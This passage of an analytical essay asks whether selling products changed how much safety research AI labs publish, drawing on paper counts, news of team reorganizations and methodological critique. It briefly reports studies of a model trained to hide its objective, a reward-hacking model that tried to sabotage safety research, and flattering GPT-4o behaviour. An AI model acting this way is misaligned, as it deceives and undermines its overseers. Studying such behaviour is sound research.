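Only part of this depends on products. Liability depends heavily on having customers who could be harmed. But a lab needs a good reputation among researchers whether or not it sells anything, and interpretability papers may help it hire them.

### What the labs published from 2022 to 2024

Delaney and colleagues also counted the labs' papers, so their study is the best available check on whether safety research followed commercial incentives. They collected papers published between January 2022 and July 2024 that appeared on the website of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or whose first author listed one of these labs as an affiliation. They kept the papers relevant to preventing large-scale accidents or misuse and assigned each to the approach that fitted it best. They then considered what companies stood to gain from each approach, partly to account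 for research the labs don't publish.

The web summary of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives 61 papers in eight of the eleven approaches considered. The corrected report, finalized on 25 September 2024, gives 80 papers in nine of the eleven, because faulty code had excluded some relevant preprints from the earlier count. The 19 additional papers therefore reflect a correction, not growth.

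| Approach | Papers | Would it make products more useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (training models on people's judgements) | 31 | Yes, greatly |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model reasons internally) | 19 | Indirectly |
| Robustness (behaving well on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | Yes, in high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations (testing for dangerous abilities) | 9 | Perhaps, through lessons about capability |
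| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | No, it could limit them |
| Honest AI | 3 | Yes |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's deep learning) | 2 | Not soon |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Only by allowing wider use |
| Model organisms (models deliberately built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Hardly |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Yes, as agents spread |
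| Control (limiting the harm a disloyal model can do) | 0 | Only by allowing wider use |

The last column summarizes the study's own analysis. Human feedback and robustness, both commercially valuable, account for 41 of the 80 papers, and the approaches that are of little use in a product have few. This is roughly the pattern that customer demand should produce.

Two topics are exceptions to this pattern. Interpretability has the second-most papers, although its benefits to products are indirect and most customers will never notice it. Anthropic wrote 12 of those papers, and the study suggests that the company's history and values may explain this better than commercial incentives do. Honesty has only three papers despite its obvious value to customers. The labs may have done more honesty research and kept it from competitors, but allowing for that makes the incentive theory hard to test,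 because it would then fit either many papers or few.

A bigger problem is that the data begin in 2022, after OpenAI had started selling products, so they can't show whether the labs favoured different topics before. There is some reason to think they didn't. The main technique in the largest category is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced it for modern neural networks in 2017, three years before the API, and regarded it as safety research. Showing that products moved the labs towards useful topics would require the same classification for the years before 2020, and for universities, which also took up human feedback once language models became popular.

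The counts are also incomplete. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind wrote that the study missed about half of his lab's interpretability output for the period. A co-author of the study replied that the search had covered only papers on company websites and preprints with certain keywords in their titles. He added that the study counted whatever each company considered a paper, so it included Anthropic's short research updates but not similar blog posts from DeepMind. Comparisons between labs are therefore less reliable than comparisons between large topics.

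Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined a much larger set of 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities. But they took their Anthropic and OpenAI papers partly from Delaney and colleagues, so the two studies don't provide independent evidence about those labs. Their paper also notes that the earlier study covers only technical safety research done before a model's release. It therefore omits much of the work that deployment should have encouraged.

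### The forecast about neglected topics

Delaney and colleagues named three approaches that had few or no papers and that they thought companies were unlikely to gain much more reason to pursue: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They thought these might progress slowly without outside money or effort. But they added that Anthropic had pioneered model organisms and might continue that work anyway, and that DeepMind already did relevant multi-agent research that their search had missed.

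The forecast turned out wrong for model organisms. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, and three of the four teams asked to identify it succeeded. A few months later, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on bad advice in narrow subjects and studied why they then misbehaved more widely. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage safety research. By July 2026, OpenAI was building evaluations from the failures of a model it had wanted to use, so it didn't have to create a misbehaving one on purpose.

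Multi-agent safety is less clear. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, discusses how to contain the risks if very general abilities emerge from many cooperating agents. It is plainly research on the neglected topic, but it proposes a framework and isn't evidence of a large programme. The forecast still looks right for safety by design. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes software that surrounds a language model so that hostile text can't redirect its actions. The model is an ordinary one, whereas Delaney and colleagues used "safety by design" to mean alternatives to deep learning. These are individual papers, and only a recount under the original rules could measure how much each topic grew.

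The growth of research on model organisms is hard to reconcile with the view that commercial incentives drive the labs' safety research. Delaney and colleagues expected bad publicity and legal risk to discourage this work, but the labs did it anyway. Their researchers may have thought it important, a motive that Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out of their analysis. More capable models also made the subject more interesting, and OpenAI's paper followed up a discovery that Betley and colleagues, mostly outside the big labs, had published earlier in 2025. None of these explanations depends on the labs selling products. MacDiarmid and colleagues did use programming tasks from Anthropic's real training of Claude, so the product business provided the setting for their experiment, but that is a weaker claim than that customers or regulators created the demand for the research.

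### When work on the product counts as safety

The other main objection is that training that makes a model sellable may count as safety research only because people call it that. A language model without RLHF often continues a user's question instead of answering it. Any company that wanted to sell a chatbot would have to fix this, even if it cared nothing about safety.

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic distinguishes "alignment capabilities", methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, from "alignment science", which checks whether those methods really work. It accepts that the methods are often economically valuable and that people dispute whether RLHF was really safety research. But it argues that later safety methods, including its own Constitutional AI, could not have existed without RLHF. It adds that other developers may invest more in safety if they see that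 it makes models more valuable.

This is a good defence of RLHF, but a much weaker defence of every paper that refines it. Conmy complained that the study's human feedback category included almost any paper on later-stage training that mentioned aligning something. Without that category, the labs' total falls from 80 papers to 49.

Whether papers on human feedback count as safety research could even reverse an estimate of the effect of products. In an invented example, a lab publishes 4 papers on human feedback and 6 on other safety topics before it has products, and 24 and 12 afterwards. Universities' safety output grows by a factor of 2.5 on either definition. The lab's safety output grows faster than that, by a factor of 3.6, if human feedback counts, but more slowly, by a factor of 2, if it doesn't.

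| | Before | After | Growth factor | Compared with universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 10 | 36 | 3.6 | 44% more |
| Without human feedback | 6 | 12 | 2.0 | 20% less |

Products seem to have increased the lab's safety research if work on human feedback is counted, and to have reduced it if that work is left out. Leaving out all of this work would be a mistake, because some of it is real safety research that products may have caused. But including all of it credits products with routine improvements that a lab had to make to sell anything.

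Papers would be better classified by whether they deal with harms that the market wouldn't correct by itself. Sycophancy is one such harm. OpenAI's trials of the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release suggested that the small number of users who tried it liked it. Research that makes a model less agreeable than its users would prefer is hard to explain as product improvement, even though it uses the same training methods as product work.

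## The view that selling products cut or redirected published safety research

Critics of commercialization argue that a company that sells products moves its researchers onto the next release, studies the problems that get in the way of sales, and withholds results that could embarrass it or help a competitor. Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, until he quit in 2024. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), he complained that the company was ignoring safety in favour of building shiny products.

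Moving researchers off safety should reduce the number of safety papers. Changing the topics they study could leave the number the same, and secrecy could reduce it even if the research grew. The critics could be right about only one of these changes, so each needs its own evidence.

### What companies and universities study

The largest study on the critics' side is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. Strauss and colleagues compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. They found 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with a term such as "language model" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. They kept those that also contained a word such as "safety", "bias" or "evaluation", and had a language model check each one. This left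 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. This broad definition covers performance tests, privacy and bias as well as alignment.

Strauss and colleagues sorted these papers into eight categories and found that company research had grown fastest in alignment, which is work on making a model behave as people intend, and in testing and evaluation, most of it done before a model's release. Companies published little on policy, AI agents or the effects of products already in use, and only academics now paid attention to ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives explain much of this. A company's records of how its chatbot behaves with millions of users would be ideal for research, but publishing the findings could invite lawsuits.

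But companies might have moved towards alignment even without products. Strauss and colleagues name a second cause of the shift, the belief that highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe, and trace it to writers who were active long before the labs sold anything. Whether the shift is a loss also depends on the definition of safety. Under Silva's narrow definition, alignment is central to safety and most research on bias falls outside it, so the same shift would look like growth.

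Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance and misinformation. These papers made up 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. The table gives their fractional counts and the number per 1,000 generative AI papers from each group.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 | Companies, per 1,000 |
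|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy (invented facts, coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Behaviour (flattery, persuasion, addiction) | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Relative to their size, the companies published less than half as much as the universities on medicine and misinformation but twice as much on accuracy. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so this pattern fits equally well with the claim that products steer research towards what sells and the view that customer demand enlarges safety research. Research on flattery and persuasion is a better test, because a company may profit from a chatbot that flatters its users and has little reason to publicize the problem. The two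 groups wrote about equally often on these subjects, but the comparison includes only six company papers, so it is weak evidence.

The gap between 4% and 6% is weak evidence for the critics. A paper could qualify by containing the word "hospital", "marketing" or "financial", so a university paper on using a language model to read company accounts would have widened the gap. By the study's own breakdown, the language model classed only about 40% of the qualifying papers as safety research. The figures also combine more than five years. Universities with medical schools probably wrote more about medicine than AI companies did long before ChatGPT, and products can't have caused a difference that already existed.

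One figure, given only in a footnote, is evidence against the critics' view. Safety and reliability accounted for 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. The difference could reflect greater interest in safety at the companies, but they also had more reason to keep their other research secret. If they published all of their safety research and held back about 30% of everything else, safety made up the same share of their total research as it did of the universities'. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they held back more or less than that.

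### Papers missing from the database

Most of the data came from OpenAlex, an open database of research publications, which contained no Anthropic papers. Strauss and colleagues filled this gap by collecting papers and research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, but they didn't do the same for Meta. A short research post could therefore count as a paper if it came from Anthropic but not if it came from Meta. They also left out system cards, the reports labs publish on testing new models, although these contain a good deal of the safety work that labs do on their products.

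Strauss and colleagues themselves noticed that the data also lacked the final version of OpenAI's best-known alignment paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which described the method behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper had about 13,000 citations, and all of OpenAI's other papers in the data together had 17,709, so the omission left out more than two-fifths of the lab's citations. One missing paper barely changes a count of papers, but a database that lacks one of the most cited papers in the field probably lacks many obscure ones too.

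The study lists 6,104 papers under "all generative AI" for the universities and 2,157 for the companies, which adds up to 8,261 instead of the total of 9,439. The difference of 1,178 is exactly the number of safety papers, so the figures labelled "all" probably exclude them. If so, the fractional counts give safety shares of 12% for the universities and 17% for the companies, close to the published shares. If the label is correct, the shares are 14% and 20%, and the companies' share is still higher.

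These gaps matter most for the evidence that companies have become more secretive. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the number of generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may have withheld papers for competitive reasons and that it had changed from a pure research lab into the developer of Gemini, Google's main AI model. They counted Google's and DeepMind's papers together, so the 2023 merger of the two research groups shouldn't have caused the fall.

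But the numbers also fell markedly at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which sold no chatbots. Researchers there are unlikely to have lost interest in language models in 2024, when the three conferences discussed earlier accepted 35% more papers than the year before and the number of preprints on arXiv, the main server for AI papers, also rose. The most likely explanation is that OpenAlex had not yet collected all the papers from 2024, or had failed to match some of them to their authors' institutions.

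Using the universities' fall to correct DeepMind's would remove this error only if the database had missed the same proportion of both groups' papers. If it missed 20% of everyone's papers in 2024 and DeepMind's count fell from 100 to 50, DeepMind's true total would be 62.5, a fall of 37.5%. But the losses were probably unequal, because OpenAlex leaves out papers that appear only on company websites. If DeepMind had started publishing more of its work only on its website, its count would have dropped further than the universities' without any increase in secrecy. The counts also cover all generative AI papers. Company papers on alignment and testing were increasing over the period as a whole, so a fall in the total doesn't imply a fall in safety research.

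### What the labs list on their own websites

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* avoids OpenAlex's gaps by counting what the labs themselves list. It shows the safety share falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Finke calls the fall at Anthropic "very robust" and concludes that its reputation as the safety company comes mostly from 2023. That would fit the critics' view, since Anthropic's product business grew enormously after 2023, but the rise at OpenAI does not fit it, because OpenAI is the lab they most often accuse of neglecting safety.

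Neither trend supports a firm conclusion. Finke points out that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while its product researchers, such as those behind the programming tool Claude Code, publish more. A larger problem is that the count left out the separate Anthropic site. One reader produced a list of 15 posts found only there, including one about a joint exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. A language model compiled the list, and at least one entry is a recruitment announcement, but most of the posts are clearly about safety and their subjects suggest they are recent.

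Fifteen posts are a lot compared with Anthropic's total of 86. If safety posts made up 26 of the first 43 and 17 of the last 43, their share would have fallen from 60% to 40%. Adding 15 recent safety posts would raise the later share to 32 out of 58, or 55%, and remove about three-quarters of the decline.

OpenAI's 59 posts span 2016 to 2025, about six a year, so two or three posts can change the share for any one year. Google DeepMind's 233 papers are a better sample, but its index begins in 2023, the year of the merger with Google Brain, so it has no "before" period for a difference-in-differences calculation.

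One or two other readers objected to measuring safety research as a share of everything a lab publishes. DeepMind publishes a lot of research in biology and other sciences, which lowers its safety share but doesn't reflect its priorities for language models. All three labs also keep most of their research on making language models more capable private. To judge a lab's priorities, we would need to know what fraction of its work on its most advanced language models goes to safety, but too little of that work is public to calculate this.

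The total number of papers DeepMind publishes, against which its safety share is measured, is also changing. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, citing a July 2026 Financial Times report, reports that most of the original authors on the papers about AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had moved to other projects in the past year. Some moved to projects involving Gemini, and almost a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. If scientists who used to publish biology papers now do unpublished work on Gemini, DeepMind's safety share will rise even if its safety teams publish no more than before.

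### Publication limits at Google DeepMind

Reports from inside DeepMind are better evidence of secrecy than any of these counts. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the lab had made it harder to publish. Extracts in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describe a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and say that authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers today. (Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017.) A former researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, said that the company now cared more about products and less about publishing results for the public good.

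Many outlets repeated these claims, including The Next Web in *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), but the claims all came from the same seven people. Even so, they are specific, and several of the seven had direct experience of the process.

It is less clear how much safety research the limits affected. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or that described weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Finding weaknesses in models is much of what safety researchers do, so some of this was probably safety research. Finke's account is second-hand, but he adds that safety researchers he knows at DeepMind seem to have more trouble getting resources or permission to publish. But DeepMind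 kept publishing safety papers in 2025, including the work on multi-agent risks and hostile prompts discussed earlier.

Although an embargo only delays papers, it lowers every year's count in a growing field. Suppose a lab's safety output doubles each year, as the number of safety papers at the three conferences did between 2024 and 2025. Under a six-month embargo, the lab would be publishing papers it finished half a year earlier, when it was producing 29% less, so a count of its papers would stay 29% below its real output for as long as the growth lasted.

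Google has also released products before the safety information meant to accompany them. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported in April 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had come out without its safety report, apparently breaking promises Google had made to the American government and at international summits. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust over the delay (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Most counts of research papers would miss this delay because they leave out safety reports.

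Former employees could tell outsiders which papers a lab suppressed, but some at DeepMind may have been afraid to. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a clause in some British contracts that forbids staff to criticize Google for life. The clause became public in October 2026, after two researchers resigned over the company's military work. Google has dropped the lifetime part for new employees, and an executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave, but existing contracts have not changed. The clause restricts criticism, not research papers, but without it there might have been more than seven sources.

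### Safety teams at OpenAI and Google

In OpenAI's case, the critics point mostly to what happened to its safety teams. The company dissolved its superalignment team and later its AGI readiness team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that the company also broke up a seven-person mission alignment team in February 2026. That breakup probably shouldn't count as a loss of safety research, since OpenAI had set up the team to promote the company's mission, and its members moved to other teams.

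OpenAI made larger changes in the summer. In July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company had put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a head of research. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks.

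OpenAI denies disbanding its AI risk team. A spokesperson told The Next Web and ETV Bharat that the team still existed, and ETV Bharat reported the reply in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). According to the spokesperson, the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The disagreement is partly about wording, since by The Next Web's account nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate risks. The team's former head stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, and nobody seems to have lost a job.

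OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, which suggests a commercial motive. But The Next Web gives a reasonable argument for the new arrangement. Specialists who sit with the engineers may find it easier to get a problem fixed than a separate team whose reports the engineers can ignore, though they may also find it harder to object to a launch their colleagues are working towards. Either effect could occur without changing the number of papers much.

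Closing a team reduces published research only if its members leave, stop doing safety research or stop publishing it. So far the counts show no clear effect. OpenAI lost Leike and the superalignment team, yet Finke found a rising safety share over a period that included both losses. The rough headcounts described earlier fall at OpenAI, but they are too uncertain to establish a decline. The changes of 2026 came too late to affect any of these figures.

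When safety researchers leave a lab for an organization in the comparison group, difference-in-differences exaggerates the loss of safety research. Suppose a researcher who writes four safety papers a year moves from OpenAI to a nonprofit in that group and keeps publishing at the same rate. OpenAI's output falls by four papers a year and the comparison group's rises by four, so the estimated effect of selling products falls by eight, even though the total number of safety papers is unchanged.

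Google's reorganization could also make published safety research appear to fall when it has not. In late August, *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that Google was moving a team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its public policy and lobbying division. The team checks models for risks such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, and it studies the psychological effects of chatbots. Some members feared that they would lose independence and access to the developers. Google responded that the move would give the team more influence on Google's products. Helen King, who leads the team, said that it would keep its staff and computing power and that publishing results would remain important. If she is right, the team will publish as much as before, but a count of DeepMind's papers will still drop if the team's papers no longer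 carry DeepMind's name.

### Research done and research released

Published output depends on how much research a lab does and on how much of it the lab releases:

$$\text{published papers} = \text{research done} \times \text{fraction released}.$$

Suppose a lab completes 100 safety studies a year before it has products and publishes 80% of them, or 80 papers. Its revenue then pays for more researchers, who complete 150 studies a year, but the lab becomes more secretive and publishes only 48% of them, or 72 papers. Judged by its papers, the lab appears to have cut its safety research by 10%, although it is doing 50% more. Because the share it publishes fell by 40%, its research would have had to grow by 67% to keep the number of papers level.

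In this example, products both enlarged safety research and led to secrecy, but the count of published papers supports only the second claim and seems to refute the first. A perfect comparison group wouldn't help. If universities completed and released the same amount of research throughout, difference-in-differences would correctly estimate a 10% fall in published papers, but it couldn't separate the effect of more research from the effect of less openness.

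A lab's safety share can rise even as it publishes fewer safety papers, if its other publications fall by a larger proportion. Suppose a lab completes 15 safety studies and 85 others every year. At first it publishes 80% of both, or 12 safety papers and 68 others, so its safety share is 15%. Later it publishes 60% of its safety studies and 40% of the rest, or 9 and 34. Its research has not changed, but it publishes a quarter fewer safety papers and its safety share has risen to 21%. Selective withholding of this kind could explain the rise that Finke found at OpenAI and the companies' lead over the universities in the study by Strauss and colleagues, and neither source rules this out.

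Outsiders would need to know how many safety papers researchers submitted for internal approval each year, how many the lab approved and how long approval took to measure the fraction released. A lab could publish those numbers without revealing any results. Until one does, the evidence consists of accounts from current and former staff, who can say that release became harder but not by how much.

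Whether the amount of safety research a lab does matters more than the amount it publishes depends on why one is asking. Unpublished research can still make the lab's own models safer, so a user of ChatGPT or Gemini may benefit from a study that nobody outside the company reads. But such research doesn't help other developers, and outsiders can't check it.

Labs are also unlikely to choose at random which papers to hold back. If a lab withholds 5 of its 50 safety papers, the count falls by 10%, too little to detect in any of the data discussed here. But if the Financial Times's sources are right about what DeepMind held back, those five would tend to be the papers that expose a weakness in a model already on sale, which are the ones outsiders most need to read.

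## Public attention and more capable models as rival explanations

Since 2022, the public has begun to pay attention to AI, and the models have become far more capable. Both changes affected universities, which have no chatbots to sell, as well as the labs. Either could have raised a lab's safety output even if its products had no effect. Both are hard to separate from the products, because the attention began with a product launch and the labs sell the more capable models.

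### Why a date can't separate the launch from the attention

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 both launched a product and set off the surge of public attention. Comparing the months before and after the launch therefore can't separate their effects. If OpenAI's safety output triples after the launch, the product, the attention or both could be responsible. More data from OpenAI won't help, because the product and the attention are present in exactly the same months.

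ChatGPT's launch in particular makes the effect of selling products hard to separate from the effect of public attention. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since June 2020 and drawn far less attention. The public responded to a free chat window, which a lab with no interest in making money could also have opened. The 29 months between the API and ChatGPT could in principle show what selling does without a surge of attention, but safety papers were too rare in those months to measure it. The three machine learning conferences together accepted only 48 in 2022.

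A comparison group solves the problem only if attention affected it as much as it affected the lab. Suppose products multiply a lab's safety output by $P$, attention multiplies it by $A_L$ and more capable models by $K_L$. For universities, the factors for attention and capability are $A_U$ and $K_U$. Leaving aside any effect of the lab's products on the universities,

$$\frac{\text{lab's growth factor}}{\text{universities' growth factor}} = P \times \frac{A_L}{A_U} \times \frac{K_L}{K_U}.$$

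The ratio equals $P$ only if the last two fractions are 1 or cancel out. Suppose attention doubles output in both groups, while more capable models double it at the universities but triple it at the lab, whose researchers can use each model before outsiders can. If $P$ is exactly 1, the universities' output grows fourfold and the lab's sixfold, so the lab's products appear to have raised its output by 50% when they had no effect.

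Public attention could also bias the result in the other direction. Lab researchers already worked on language models in 2022, so the attention gave them less reason to change subjects than it gave a professor who worked on image classifiers. If this makes $A_L$ smaller than $A_U$, the comparison will understate how much products changed the lab's research.

Subtracting the attention is also a mistake when estimating the full effect of the industry's turn to products, including the effect on universities, because ChatGPT created much of that attention. The ratio misses this part of the effect, since anything that doubles both groups' output leaves the ratio unchanged.

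### Studies that use the release as a natural experiment

Researchers studying other subjects have run into the same difficulty, and several have treated ChatGPT's release as a natural experiment, an event outside people's control that affects some of them more than others. In an early example, *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall*, Li, Dinh and colleagues (2024) tested whether the release led to more varied collaboration by comparing 59,293 papers about language models with 70,945 about machine learning and 73,110 about neither. They measured variety with an entropy score, which is zero if a paper's authors all come from one institution and rises as they spread over more. After the release, the score for papers on language models rose relative to the comparison papers in computer science and social science, and fell relative to them in economics.

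Li and colleagues take a confidence interval that excludes zero to mean that ChatGPT had a real effect. But the interval accounts only for chance. The release also led people in medicine and the social sciences to start writing about language models, so the average score could change even if no individual researcher collaborated differently. Splitting the papers by field reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because newcomers also arrived within each field.

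Comparing safety papers with other papers would have the same problem. A more reliable approach is to track the same institutions, or even the same people, through both periods.

Safari and Babaei are more cautious in their study of novelty in information systems journals. They describe their method as similar to difference-in-differences, but not a standard comparison of treated and untreated groups, because both of their groups had access to ChatGPT.

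They also rescaled novelty so that its average is zero in every year, so their measure wouldn't have changed if ChatGPT had made every article less novel by the same amount. Similarly, a comparison of labs with universities can't detect attention that raised both groups' output in the same proportion.

Before 2023, articles from outside the English-dominant countries were more novel than articles from those countries by 0.201 standard deviations. Their relative fall of 0.176 closed most of that gap, so the two groups may simply have been converging, which makes the cause harder to identify. When Safari and Babaei restricted the data to 1,079 authors who published in both periods, the estimate had the same sign but was too imprecise to confirm the result.

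*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) identifies a more basic fault in a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, which reported that researchers posted more papers after they started using language models. Kusumegi and colleagues dated each researcher's first use from the month in which a detector first flagged one of that researcher's abstracts as machine-assisted.

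Someone who posts five papers in a month has more chances to trigger the detector than someone who posts one. The months before the first flag contain no flagged papers, so they tend to be months with few papers. If papers arrive at random at a steady rate and the detector flags a fifth of them, output in the month before the first flag will average 20% below normal. Normal months afterwards will then look like a 25% increase.

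Renault and colleagues confirmed this with real data. They replicated the original study and found an average effect of 0.36 on a logarithmic scale, or about 43% more papers. When they replaced the detector with one that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find", they got 0.37. Flagging papers at random gave 0.30. They also applied the original detector to 2020–2022, with a pretend release date in December 2020, when ChatGPT didn't exist, and still got 0.11.

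They claim only that this method would find an effect of language models on output whether or not one exists. An analyst who used a lab's publications to date its turn to products would risk the same error. The date should come from something other than the papers, such as the opening of an API. Repeating the calculation with a false date is also an easy check, and it would be worth doing for any lab with enough early papers.

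### Countries and topics with less exposure

A better comparison would use groups that ChatGPT reached to different degrees. The countries where OpenAI blocks access, including China and Russia, are clearly not an untreated group, because researchers there used ChatGPT anyway. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) measured this with a classifier that recognizes words early versions of ChatGPT favoured, such as "delve". It estimated that ChatGPT had been used in about 12.6% of preprints by August 2023, and that use was 7.7% higher in the blocked countries. Even an effective block would not have stopped people from reading about ChatGPT.

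Paper topics are more useful because they show that AI research did not grow evenly after 2022. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five AI conferences. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". There were 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, grew smoothly over the same years.

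This makes general enthusiasm for AI an unlikely explanation by itself, but enthusiasm for language models in particular remains a possible one. Researchers may also have been responding to more capable models. Khanbayov and Kurban found a comparable surge in work on diffusion models, which generate images, from about 128 papers in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. They trace its start to a technical advance published in 2020. A surge like this can evidently start without a chatbot, although image generators also received plenty of publicity.

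Growth in language-model papers also gives a rough idea of how much of the rise in safety research needs a separate explanation. These papers grew at least 10.9-fold between 2022 and 2025. At that rate, the 48 safety papers accepted by the three conferences in 2022 would have grown to about 525 in 2025. The actual number was 744, so keeping pace with language-model research would account for more than two-thirds of the increase. This fraction is approximate because the keyword count of language-model papers covers a different set of conferences. The count also combines the effects of public attention and more capable models, since both drew people to language models.

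*Brainrot* counts about 600 safety papers in 2022 and just over 2,000 in 2025, using a broad definition of safety. Its count of generative AI papers, from an overlapping set of conferences, rose from about 900 to 9,000 over the same period. Broadly defined safety research therefore grew much more slowly than research on the technology that is supposed to have inspired it.

ChatGPT could also have raised output by helping people write papers, but this effect seems far too small to explain a fifteenfold rise. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) puts the gain in the social and behavioural sciences at roughly 0.46 papers per researcher in 2025. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million papers in five disciplines and found that most trends from before 2023 continued.

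Mathematics may be an exception, but only recently. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) compares the number of new mathematics papers in a preprint archive with a "synthetic" version of mathematics, built from other subjects whose output had tracked it closely. From January to August 2026 there were 47,127 real papers and 42,113 synthetic ones, a gap of 11.9%. The same method gave gaps of 1.1% in 2023, 1.9% in 2024 and −6.6% in 2025. The 2025 error is more than half the size of the 2026 gap, so the 2026 increase may be smaller than it looks. Researchers in the other subjects also had language models, so the gap measures only how much more mathematics changed than those subjects did.

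### Publication delay

Even a sudden change in researchers' work at the end of 2022 would show up only gradually in their publications. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's influence on the wording of journal articles became statistically detectable only in 2024, and attributes the lag to slow adoption, peer review and publication schedules.

Conferences publish research faster than journals, but there is still a delay. Submissions to ICLR 2023 closed in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and submissions to ICML 2023 closed in January, about eight weeks after the release. According to Silva, the two conferences accepted 1,573 and 1,828 papers that year, just over half of the 6,619 accepted at the three conferences. Most of the 2023 papers therefore fall in the "before" period or very close to it.

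The earlier projection of 120 safety papers in 2025 assumed growth of 36% a year, the rate from 2020 to 2022. Counting 2023 as "before" raises the earlier growth rate to 57% a year and the projection for 2025 to 250 papers. The unexplained part of the 744 papers then falls by about a fifth, from 624 to 494, which still leaves a large acceleration.

Preprints avoid most of this delay. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts each preprint that contains safety phrases once, by submission date. The total rose from 351 in 2021 to 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. Growth jumped from 22% in 2022 to 108% in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release. Part of the jump may reflect a change in vocabulary, because a keyword search finds a line of research only after people have agreed on a name for it. Yearly totals also can't show whether growth sped up in December 2022 or the following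 summer, but monthly counts of the same preprints could.

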